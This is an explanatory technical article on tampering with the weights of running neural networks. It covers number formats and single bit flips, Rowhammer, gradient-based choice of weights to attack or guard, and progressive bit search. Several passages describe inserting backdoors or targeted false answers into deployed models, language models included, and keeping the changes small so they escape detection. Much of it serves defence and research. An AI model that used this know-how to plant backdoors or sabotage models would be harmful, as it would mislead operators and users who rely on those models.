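# Detecting tampering with neural network weights in memory, and how gradients locate influential parameters

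## Model weights in memory and what it means to tamper with them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on written instructions. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the program combines them with each new input to produce an output. In-memory tampering means changing some of the weights in a model that is already running, so that it gives different answers even though its code and the file it was loaded from are unchanged.

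Computer security research covers how someone could alter a computer's memory and how its operator could notice. Researchers also use calculus to find the most influential weights, because most weights can change a little without visible effect but a few can't. They start from a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from stated targets. For an image classifier, the loss is close to zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right label, and large when it gives it to a wrong one. The gradient contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. If a weight's gradient is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003.

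The loss measures how far the network's output is from a chosen answer, which is the right answer for a defender and may be a particular wrong one for an attacker. The gradient of that loss helps an attacker pick which weights to change, and a defender can use the same calculation to pick which to guard. The gradient describes only slight changes, so neither can rely on it alone. A parameter is influential if a feasible change to it moves the chosen loss a lot, and feasibility depends on where the weights are stored, how the machine encodes them in bits, and what access the attacker has.

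### From the file to the accelerator

A model normally arrives as one or more checkpoint files on disk. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes the traditional loading procedure, in which the system reads the arrays of weights one by one into main memory and then copies them into the memory of the GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. In *Breaking the Ice*, a study of the widely used serving program vLLM, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) note that 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each take up about 3.6 GB. Loading the weights took between half a second and a second for models of roughly that size, and nearly five seconds for one with 16 billion. In those tests the operating system had already cached the file's contents in main memory, so the same weights ended up on disk, in main memory and in GPU memory. On machines where the CPU and GPU share a single memory, a loader may use the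 mapped file contents directly or pass them through a temporary buffer first, according to *UMLoad* (2026).

Once loaded, the weights stay in memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes GPU memory in a serving system as in effect read-only, because the GPU reads the weights for every pass through the network and never modifies them, across what may be millions of requests in one deployment. A check that runs only during the seconds of loading does not cover the time spent serving those requests.

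Running a network does not check its weights, because multiplication works equally well on a wrong number. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) pointed out in *Bit-Flip Attack* that phones and other small devices normally lack an effective integrity check. Some hardware adds error-correcting codes, which repair a limited number of flipped bits, but these don't catch a wrong value that a program writes in the ordinary way, because the hardware stores a new, valid code with it. The defender's big advantage is that the weights should never change during service, so any difference from the original is an error, and nobody has to judge whether it was a legitimate update.

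### How one weight is stored, and what one flipped bit does

Most weights are floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The 32-bit format (FP32) has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the weight 0.15625, or 1.25 × 2^−3, as its example. The stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping its top bit changes the exponent to 252 and the weight to 1.25 × 2^125, a number with 38 digits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead increases the weight by about 0.000000015.

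Two 16-bit formats take less space than 32-bit floating point (float32). Bfloat16 (BF16) keeps float32's eight exponent bits and cuts the fraction to seven bits, while float16 (FP16) has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits.

A quantised model stores each weight as a small integer, and many weights share one scale. In the scheme of Rakin and colleagues, the scale for 8-bit weights is the largest weight in the layer divided by 127. The integers are in two's complement, where the top bit represents −128 and the other seven represent 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If a layer's largest weight is 127/128, the scale is 1/128, and the weight 0.15625 is stored as the integer 20, or 00010100 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes 20 to −108, and flipping the lowest bit changes it to 21.

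| Format of the weight 0.15625 | Top bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped | Lowest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | −0.15625 | about 5.3 × 10^37 | 0.156250015 |
| BF16 | −0.15625 | about 5.3 × 10^37 | 0.15723 |
| FP16 | −0.15625 | 10,240 | 0.15637 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | −0.84375 | (no exponent) | 0.16406 |

According to *TrainSDC* (2026), flipping exponent bit *j* of a bfloat16 value, counting from zero, multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if it was 1. For the top exponent bit, the factor is 2^128. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and network weights typically lie between −1 and 1, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight catastrophically larger.

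Experimental results match the arithmetic. Hong and colleagues flipped individual bits in 19 image classifiers, testing every bit in the small ones and a sample in the large ones. Roughly half of the parameters had at least one bit that, flipped alone, cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value, and these were mainly exponent bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models, with errors injected into the computation rather than into stored weights. On a set of yes/no questions, one model scored 62.79 when the error hit the top exponent bit and between 80.46 and 92.89 when it hit any other bit. The paper also reports that quantised integers recovered best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. *LM-Fix* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting flips, found that the few flips the method missed were mostly in the lowest bits and made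 no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text.

Integer weights tolerate bit flips well because one flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight in its layer. This limit protects against random errors far better than against deliberate attacks. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-18, a quantised image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they used gradients to help choose the bits, flipping 13 of the model's 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

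### Two kinds of write access

Published attacks differ greatly in what the attacker can write to memory, and their main results are hard to interpret without knowing what access each attack assumes.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can already run code on the victim's machine, with administrator rights if needed, and can set any weight to any value. The attack still keeps the changes few and small, because sending many megabytes of new weights to the machine might alert an intrusion detection system.

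An attacker with administrator rights could inject code instead of changing weights. The paper argues that weights are still a useful target because analysts can eventually work out what injected code does, whereas nobody can reliably tell what a changed weight is for. It adds that changing numerical data doesn't crash the program the way faulty injected code often does. The first point seems right, but it concerns the investigation after tampering is discovered and has little bearing on whether the operator discovers it.

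An attacker without such rights may still be able to flip bits through a hardware fault. The best-known is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows. The chip determines which bits can flip and in which direction. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and the pattern differs even between identical chips from one manufacturer. Rowhammer also flips bits the attacker did not target, which may spoil the intended effect. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip an intended bit, from a "blind" one, who does not know where in the model the flip lands.

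Much of the literature ignores this difficulty. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) complained that software simulations of weight changes are often unrealistic, because real memory restricts which bits can flip. Roy and colleagues examined two early attacks on a small classifier, which need 84 and 12 freely chosen bit flips, and judged both impossible on real memory. Both groups were presenting their own attacks, so they had reason to stress the point, but it is hard to dispute when one memory cell in two thousand is vulnerable.

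The two kinds of access call for different defences. A privileged attacker can choose values that look ordinary for their layer, and may well be able to disable a checking program running on the same machine. An attacker limited to bit flips can change a weight only by the amounts its number format allows. In floating-point weights, the most damaging flips produce extremely large numbers, which even a simple range check could catch.

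### Three aims

The crudest attacks aim to destroy the model's accuracy, making it useless to everyone. *ObfusBFA* (2025) calls these untargeted attacks, and the 13 bit flips in ResNet-18 are the standard example.

A more selective attacker wants wrong outputs for chosen inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere. The attack in *TFL* (2026) is designed to make a language model give a specified false answer to particular prompts while still answering unrelated queries correctly, typically by flipping fewer than 50 bits.

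The third aim is to insert a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern that the attacker can add to any input, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Let *w′* be the tampered weights, *x* an ordinary input with correct label *y*, δ the trigger and *t* the attacker's chosen output. The attacker wants *f*(*x*; *w′*) = *y* and *f*(*x* + δ; *w′*) = *t*. The trigger need not be visible. For a network that screens PDF files for malicious content, Costales and colleagues used two harmless properties together, an author field of length five and a count of two images. Backdoors are older than this line of work, but *TBT* (2019) claims to be the first to insert one by changing a small number of weights after deployment.

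Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Costales and colleagues call a change to the weights effective if clean accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and the attack success rate is above 90%. They call it highly effective if clean accuracy falls by less than one point and the success rate is above 95%.

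A backdoor is the hardest of these to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Ruined accuracy shows up in any routine test, and users soon complain about it. A false answer to a chosen prompt is harder to find, but the prompt is an ordinary one, so an honest user may eventually send it and recognise the mistake. Honest users have no reason to send a backdoor's trigger, and a test set won't contain it either, so an operator can measure clean accuracy every day without detecting the backdoor. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much, because there is no known way to tell from a changed weight's value what the change is for.

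All of this holds only if clean accuracy stays the same. On real memory chips, Roy and colleagues report attack success close to 90% with clean accuracy above 83%. Rakin and colleagues measured about 92% accuracy on the same image set for untampered networks of one of the types that Roy and colleagues attacked. The two sets of networks may not be strictly comparable, but if the gap is real, it is large enough for a careful operator to notice.

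### Poisoned data, altered files and accidental errors

Backdoors can also get into a model before it runs. An attacker can poison the training data with examples from which the network learns the trigger, or alter the model file before delivery so that the victim unknowingly installs a compromised model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning, and also includes model poisoning under supply-chain attacks. Its index has no separate entry for changing the weights of a running model.

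The difference matters because each check covers one stage. Inspecting the training data can expose poisoning, and testing the finished model before deployment may expose either kind of early backdoor, but both happen too early to catch in-memory tampering. A cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint of its contents, will still match when only the copy in memory is wrong. Comparing the running weights with the file will find no difference if the file was already bad when it was loaded. Because in-memory tampering leaves the file intact, restarting the model normally restores the correct weights and erases the evidence.

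Memory errors also occur without an attack. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for monitoring hardware, treats deliberate bit flips and accidental ones, such as those caused by radiation, as the same problem for a detector. Most accidental flips do little damage. If 40 to 50% of a network's 32-bit weights contain at least one dangerous bit, as Hong and colleagues estimate, then a random flip has at least a one-in-eighty chance of doing visible damage. The chance is much lower for weights stored as 8-bit integers.

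Small accidental errors can also be hard to detect from a model's outputs. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated single bit flips in a language model's cache, the intermediate results that a server keeps in GPU memory and reuses across requests. They measured the harm from flipping the sign bit or the top fraction bit. They also flipped the top exponent bit at three places to confirm that the injection took effect, and at two of them the answers became incoherent. Flipping the fraction bit changed about 13% of previously correct answers to programming problems, but only 2.3% of the changed answers were wrong. On trivia questions, only 0.5% of answers changed, but 59% of those became wrong. The wrong answers resembled the model's usual mistakes, and Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should look for flips by checking the cached blocks rather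 than watching the outputs. They didn't test flips in the weights, but a slightly wrong weight could plausibly be just as hard to detect from the outputs.

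## How gradients measure the influence of a parameter

Testing every possible change to a large network would take far too long. For the ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues attacked, testing each bit flip separately would mean running a set of test images through the network 93 million times. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of changing each weight and takes about as much computation as a few runs. The estimates are less accurate for larger changes, including the most damaging bit flips.

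### The first-order estimate

Let *L*(*w*) be the loss as a function of a single weight *w*, while the inputs and all the other weights stay fixed. The gradient *g* is the slope of this curve at the weight's current value. By definition, it is the number that the ratio [*L*(*w* + *d*) − *L*(*w*)] / *d* approaches as the change *d* shrinks towards zero. When *d* is small but not zero, the ratio is still close to *g*, and multiplying by *d* gives the first-order estimate:

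*L*(*w* + *d*) − *L*(*w*) ≈ *g* × *d*.

If several weights change together, the estimate is the sum of their separate products.

A weight's influence depends equally on its gradient and on how far an attacker can change it. A weight with gradient 50 that an attacker can change by only 0.001 moves the loss by about 0.05, while a weight with gradient 2 that the attacker can change by 1 moves it by about 2. The direction of the change also matters, because if the gradient is negative, raising the weight lowers the loss, and an attacker has to reduce the weight to do harm.

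Costales and colleagues assume an attacker who can write any value, so they pick the weights with the largest average gradients and then set the size of each change by retraining. If the attacker flips bits instead, the number format fixes in advance how much each flip changes a weight.

Some published scores leave out the size of the change. *DADP* (2026), which proposes a way of deleting unneeded weights, starts from the first-order estimate of how setting a weight to zero affects the loss. The change is *d* = −*w*, so the estimated effect is −*g* × *w*. *DADP* then divides by the size of the weight, which leaves only the size of the gradient. Weights of 0.01 and 1 with equal gradients get the same score, although the estimated effect of deleting the second is a hundred times larger.

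### When curvature takes over

The first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line. Adding the next term of the Taylor series, the standard way of approximating a curve near a point, allows for its bend:

*L*(*w* + *d*) − *L*(*w*) ≈ *g* × *d* + ½ × *h* × *d*².

Here *h* is the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. Doubling *d* doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the second is larger once *d* exceeds 2*g*/*h*, ignoring signs. If *g* is 0.01 and *h* is 4, the second term is larger for any change above 0.005. For a change of 1.28, the first term is about 0.013 and the second about 3.3, so ranking weights by gradient would badly underestimate this weight's influence.

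With several weights, the second-order term also includes a product for every pair, ½ × *h*ᵢⱼ × *d*ᵢ × *d*ⱼ, which accounts for how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has one row and one column per weight. It has about 6.5 million entries for a network with 2,600 weights, and 137 trillion for ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million weights.

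Researchers therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, or find a substitute. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, used the diagonal for small networks, but even that took too much memory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gradients need much less computation and memory, although *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) still describes them as demanding to compute and store for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

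### Why the choice of loss matters

Training repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training data. While the average gradient is large, another small step would lower the loss further, so average gradients are near zero once training has converged.

Gradients from different training examples can cancel when averaged, as a model with one weight shows. The model multiplies its input *x* by *w*, and its loss is ½(*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the target. The gradient is (*wx* − *y*) × *x* and the second derivative is *x*². Suppose two training examples both have *x* = 2, with targets of 0.8 and 1.2. The best weight is 0.5, which gives an output of 1 for both. At this weight, the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4, so their average is zero.

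Setting this weight to zero raises the average loss from 0.02 to 0.52, although the first-order estimate is zero for any change to the weight. Since *h* is 4, the second-order term is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5, which is exactly the increase in loss.

If both targets are changed to 3 while the model and its inputs stay the same, the gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4 for each example, so the gradients don't cancel. Raising the weight by 0.1 would lower this loss by about 0.4. An attacker who wants particular wrong answers therefore gets large gradients from a model whose gradients on its own training loss are almost zero.

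The same thing happens in a classifier with the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the target label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's final scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". If the target is "cat", the gradient at the cat score is −0.02. If the target is "dog", it is 0.98 at the cat score and −0.99 at the dog score. The gradients for all the earlier weights are calculated backwards from these numbers, so they also tend to be much larger when the target is "dog".

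*DADP* derives a weight's gradient as the signal coming into the weight multiplied by the gradient at the neuron it feeds. If the neuron supplying that signal outputs zero on ordinary inputs, the weight's gradient on those inputs is zero, whatever the target. A trigger that activates the neuron makes the gradient non-zero. Costales and colleagues average the gradient over ordinary inputs mixed with triggered copies that carry the attacker's label, and they take a large average as a sign that changing the weight would help the network learn the backdoor. A defender who ranks weights only by the gradient of the ordinary loss could miss these weights.

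An attacker who only wants to ruin accuracy has to start from the ordinary loss, where the gradients are small because training has brought the model close to a minimum. Rakin and colleagues use the undamaged model's predicted labels as targets, so they don't need correctly labelled data. They can't use its full output probabilities, because comparing a model with its own exact probabilities gives a gradient of zero. Their progressive search recalculates the gradients after each bit flip, and these grow once the first flips have moved the model away from the minimum.

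### The scores used in pruning

Researchers first ranked weights by influence so that they could delete the least influential ones. This is called pruning, and it makes a network smaller and faster. Attackers and defenders look for the most influential weights instead, but the calculation for pruning is the same with *d* = −*w*, since deleting a weight sets it to zero.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by a saliency of ½*hw*², the second-order term alone. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the gradient term vanishes, and that the loss is nearly quadratic, so higher-order terms don't matter. They also ignored interactions between weights. With these simplifications, calculating the second derivatives takes about as much work as calculating the gradient. In a network for reading handwritten digits, deleting weights in order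 of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that this method often removes the wrong weights, and used the whole Hessian instead. Their score is *w*²/(2[*H*⁻¹]ⱼⱼ), where [*H*⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. It assumes that the remaining weights will adjust to make up for the deleted one, which is sensible for pruning, but tampering leaves the other weights unchanged. For a single tampered weight, the older formula ½*hw*² gives the full second-order term, and interactions between weights matter only when several change. Their warning that small weights can be necessary for low error applies to both pruning and tampering.

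Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, went back to the first-order term. They multiply each connection's weight *w* by a factor *c*, where *c* = 1 leaves the connection as it is and *c* = 0 removes it, and measure how fast the loss changes as *c* moves away from 1. A small change in *c* changes the weight by that amount times *w*, so this rate is *g* × *w*, as derived in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022). A connection's score is the absolute value of this product, divided by the sum of the absolute values over all connections. The score assumes that the slope at *c* = 1 is a reasonable predictor of how the loss changes as *c* falls to 0.

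SNIP scores the network before training, when the weights are random and the gradients haven't yet cancelled out. In a digit classifier with 267,000 weights, Lee and colleagues used these scores to remove 98% of them and then trained the rest, which raised the error from 1.7% to 2.4%. The same score can fail on a trained network. In the one-weight model above, the score is zero because the average gradient is zero.

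Molchanov and colleagues avoid some of this cancellation by calculating (*g* × *w*)² for each small batch of data and averaging the results, so positive and negative values from different batches don't cancel. Squaring also counts a parameter as important if removing it would lower the loss, which sometimes happens in real networks. On ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between their scores and the measured effect of removal was above 93%. This is the best direct evidence that gradient scores work on trained networks, but it concerns removing whole filters, which are groups of weights that detect one pattern. A bit flip usually changes only one weight, often by much more than the weight's own size.

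The remaining score uses Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a parameter. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, start from the same second-order formula as Le Cun and colleagues but replace *h* with the average squared gradient. For *N* examples with gradients *g*ₙ, the score is

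*w*² × (*g*₁² + … + *g*_N²) / (2*N*).

This needs only gradients, but it assumes that the model's predicted probabilities are close to the real distribution of answers.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show why this assumption matters in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. True Fisher information averages squared gradients over answers drawn from the model's predictions, while the empirical Fisher uses the real training answers. The empirical Fisher shrinks to zero as the model fits its training data perfectly, but the curvature generally does not. In the one-weight model, the average squared gradient is 0.16 but the curvature is 4. Using the squared loss amounts to assuming that targets vary around the output with a variance of 1. The real variance is 0.04, so the Fisher score is too small by a factor of 25.

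| Score | Formula | Value in the one-weight model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½*hw*² | 0.5 | zero gradient, no interactions |
| SNIP, before dividing by the total | size of *g* × *w* | 0 | the slope holds over the whole change |
| Molchanov and colleagues | average of (*g* × *w*)² | 0.04, one example per batch | the same, with the effect squared |
| Fisher pruning | *w*² × average of *g*² / 2 | 0.02 | predictions match the real answers |

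The true rise in the loss is 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Only the first score matches this, though the loss here is exactly quadratic, which is the case where that formula is exact. Pruning needs only the order of the weights, and a score that is too small by the same factor for every weight still ranks them correctly. A defender who wants to know how much damage a change would do also needs the size of the effect. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the true Fisher can be estimated with the same amount of computation by replacing each training answer with one drawn from the model's predictions, so there is little reason to use the empirical version.

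Pruning researchers disagree about whether to keep the first-order term after training. Theis and colleagues found that including it made their pruning worse. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that gradients of exactly zero are rare in trained image networks and that including the term significantly improved results with some curvature approximations. Both findings could be right, since the term is useful if training stopped short of a minimum but mostly noise if the gradient is averaged over only a few batches.

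Published derivations are not always consistent. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) drops the first-order term, assuming the gradient is about zero, but its final score uses the average gradient times the weight, which is the term it dropped.

### From a weight to its bits

To find the influence of a single bit, multiply the weight's gradient by the rate at which the weight changes with that bit. This is the chain rule of calculus. An 8-bit weight with scale *s* and bits *b*₇ to *b*₀ has the value

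*w* = *s* × (−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + 32*b*₅ + … + 2*b*₁ + *b*₀).

The gradient of the loss with respect to bit *i* is therefore 2^*i* × *s* × *g* for bits 0 to 6, and −2^7 × *s* × *g* for bit 7, the sign bit. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 changes the loss by about this amount, and flipping it from 1 to 0 changes the loss by about the negative of it.

For example, a weight with a scale of 0.01 and a stored value of 5 equals 0.05, and its bits are 00000101. The weight's gradient in this example is −2.

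| Bit | Flip | New weight | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | 0 to 1 | −1.23 | +2.56 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 0.69 | −1.28 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 1 to 0 | 0.01 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 1 to 0 | 0.04 | +0.02 |

Only three of the eight flips are harmful, and the sign bit accounts for nearly all of the danger. If the gradient were +2, every prediction would change sign and the worst flip would be bit 6, with a rise of 1.28. The effect of a flip depends on the stored value as well as the gradient, because the stored value determines the one direction in which each bit can change.

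The error comes from treating the loss as a straight line. Going from the weight to its bits adds no error, since the weight is an exact sum of its bits. If the second derivative were 10, flipping bit 6 would add a second-order term of about 2.05 to the predicted −1.28, so the flip would raise the loss by about 0.77 instead of lowering it.

The gradient for a quantised weight can be calculated even though the stored integer can't change by a tiny amount. The loss is a smooth enough function of scale times integer to have a slope at the stored value, and Rakin and colleagues successfully calculated this slope for 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights. *ObfusBFA* dismisses an earlier gradient-based defence as ineffective for quantised models, on the grounds that their gradients are not computable. That may be true of software that runs only integer arithmetic.

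*ObfusBFA* selects vulnerable weights by the size of their gradients, without accounting for how much each weight can change. This is reasonable within one layer of a quantised network, because the weights share a scale and flipping the sign bit always changes a weight by 128 steps, although it ignores the direction of the flip. The ranking can be wrong across layers, because their scales can differ. For example, it would place a weight with gradient 2 and scale 0.001 above one with gradient 1 and scale 0.01, even though the predicted effect of flipping the sign bit is 0.256 for the first and 1.28 for the second.

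For floating-point weights, the important bits are in the exponent. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, treat the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight as if it could vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The weight then changes at a rate of ln(2) × 2^7 × *w*, or about 89 × *w*, so the gradient for the bit is about 89 × *g* × *w*. Ranking these bits by the size of their gradients gives the same order as ranking weights by the size of *g* × *w*, the score that SNIP uses for deletion. The rankings agree because deleting a weight and flipping its exponent bit both change it in proportion to its size.

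### Where the estimate fails

In floating-point formats, the predicted size of the change can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. For the weight 0.15625, Levy and colleagues' formula predicts that flipping the top exponent bit will raise the weight by about 14, but the flip raises it by about 5 × 10^37. Adding the second-order term doesn't fix this. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that second-order pruning methods assume that the change is small and that the Hessian stays constant throughout it. Neither assumption holds for an exponent flip, and flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight isn't a small change either.

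The ranking can still be useful when the sizes are meaningless. In a small network with 50,000 weights, flipping the bit that the formula ranked highest cut accuracy by an average of 87% of its original value. The most damaging bit found by testing all the top exponent bits cut it by 88%. Both networks in the paper classify handwritten digits, an easy task, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

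Saturation causes the opposite error, making the gradient too small. Many older networks pass each neuron's total input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off near 0 and 1. Suppose a weight of 1 receives a signal of 10, so that the neuron's total input is 10 and its output is 0.99995. The curve is almost flat there, so changing the weight to −1 should lower the output by about 0.0009, according to the first-order estimate. The output actually falls to almost zero. A defender relying on gradients would give this weight a very low score.

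Lee and colleagues warn that saturation makes gradients uninformative, and they found that the scale of the signals can matter a great deal. They scored the connections of a small recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, using two kinds of random weights. In each case they removed 90% of the connections and trained the rest in the same way. The average error was about 48% when the scores came from weights with a fixed spread, and 1.8% when they came from weights that keep the signal strength steady from layer to layer.

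Flat regions can also make a huge change harmless. Most image networks now set a neuron's output to zero when its total input is negative, so a weight that becomes enormous may only fix one neuron's output at zero. This could help explain why two experiments disagree. Rakin and colleagues report that flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 malfunction. Levy and colleagues flipped one such bit at random in each of two digit classifiers, repeated the test 15 times, and found no measurable loss of accuracy.

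Interactions between weights are another source of error, because the first-order estimate adds up separate effects. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, changing the sign of either one reverses the output, but changing both leaves it unchanged. In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the predicted rise in the loss agreed well with the measured rise until they had deleted about 800 of 2,578 weights, after which the two diverged. They attributed the divergence to the neglected interactions and to higher-order terms, which matter more as larger weights are removed.

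Levy and colleagues offer a weaker example. They tested each top exponent bit of the small network separately, then flipped the most damaging ones together. Flipping 35 bits cut accuracy by 97% of its original value, but flipping 140 cut it by only 89%, and they suggest that the flips worked against each other. But random guessing among ten digits would also give a cut of about 90%, so the extra flips may just have made a reliably wrong network guess at random.

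Finally, the gradient depends on which inputs are averaged. When Lee and colleagues scored a digit classifier using a single image of an 8, the first-layer connections that survived pruning traced the shape of that 8. With larger batches, the surviving connections resembled the average of all the training images, and the pruned network made fewer errors. Rakin and colleagues tried samples of 16 to 256 images and found that 128 worked best and 16 worst, but 32 did better than 64 or 256. They ran only five trials for each size, so the order of those three is probably noise. More data of the same kind makes the average steadier, but it can't help find a weight whose neuron is active only for inputs missing from the sample.

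## Searching for the few bits that break a model

Each bit flipped in a quantised model changes the gradients of the remaining bits. If an attacker who wants to ruin the model calculates the gradient for every bit once, sorts the bits and flips the top twenty, the ranking is out of date after the first flip. Two flips that are harmful separately may cancel out.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) explains how this can happen in a filter that detects edges by subtracting one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. If the filter's two weights are 2 and −2 and the pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 0.2. Reversing the sign of the first weight changes the output to −1.8. Reversing both signs gives −0.2, and the filter still detects edges.

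Recalculating the gradients between flips avoids much of this problem. Levy and colleagues measured the benefit in a version of their attack that allows only moderate changes to each weight. They flipped 70 bits in a large network for reading handwritten digits. Choosing all 70 in one round cut accuracy by 8% of its original value, while choosing seven in each of ten rounds cut it by 84%. The difference was smaller in their small network, where one round cut accuracy by 69% and multiple rounds cut it by 89%.

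### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues call their method progressive bit search. Within each layer, the search uses gradients to pick the bit that looks most harmful. It flips that bit, runs a sample of images through the network, records the loss and restores the bit. After testing every layer, it permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most. The next round starts with new gradients from the damaged network.

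The search uses gradients only to choose among bits in the same layer, where all the weights share a scale. It chooses between layers by measured loss, because gradient estimates are less reliable there. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers of weights, so at one trial flip per layer in each round, 13 rounds need fewer than 300 trial flips, instead of one for every bit. The search can still miss a harmful bit whose gradient is small, because it never tries that bit. The number of flips it finds is enough to break the model, but the true minimum may be lower.

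Rakin and colleagues tested the search on four 8-bit image classifiers, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful when accuracy fell below 0.2%, about the level of random guessing. The flip counts in this table are medians of five trials.

| Network | Bits in its weights | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
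| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The number of flips varied between trials because each trial used a different random sample of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, most trials needed fewer than 20 flips, but one 8-bit network needed 8 to 31 and one 4-bit network needed 14 to 50. Storing weights in fewer bits gave no clear protection. In one trial the search flipped a bit and later flipped it back, so a change that damaged the network early in the attack was hindering the attack by the end.

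Rakin and colleagues also tried to train a network to withstand the attack by including a version of the network with one flipped bit in every training step. This didn't help, and they attribute this to the huge number of bits the attacker can still choose from.

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues later ran the same search on six quantised networks, five for images and one for speech. It reduced four to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips. On the other two, the search stopped when accuracy reached chance on the sample it was using, which left accuracy on the test images slightly above chance. The original result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one group's software or choice of networks.

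### Random flips and chosen flips

The quantised ResNet-18 survived 100 random flips almost undamaged, and much newer systems show the same contrast between random and chosen flips. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked quantised models that control robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements. Hundreds of random flips were harmless, but flips chosen with gradients reduced the robots' success rate to zero. Models that predict movements directly failed after one to five chosen flips, while those that refine movements gradually from random noise took roughly 100 to 300. An operator who tests a model with random flips learns how well it copes with faulty hardware, but almost nothing about how well it would withstand an attack.

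In floating-point models, by contrast, a single random flip of the top exponent bit is often enough to cause serious damage. In five ImageNet networks, Hong and colleagues found that 41% to 49% of such flips cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. When they compared flip directions in five smaller models, only flips from 0 to 1, which enlarge the weight, did this much damage. Positive weights were also more vulnerable than negative ones, because an enormous negative weight usually fixes a neuron's output at zero. When they changed one network so that its neurons could output negative values, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%.

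These figures are hard to reconcile with Levy and colleagues' tests, in which 30 random flips did no harm. If 42% of such flips were harmful, the chance of 30 harmless ones in a row would be less than one in ten million, so the two set-ups must differ in some way. Hong and colleagues' figure is probably the better guide because they tested far more flips.

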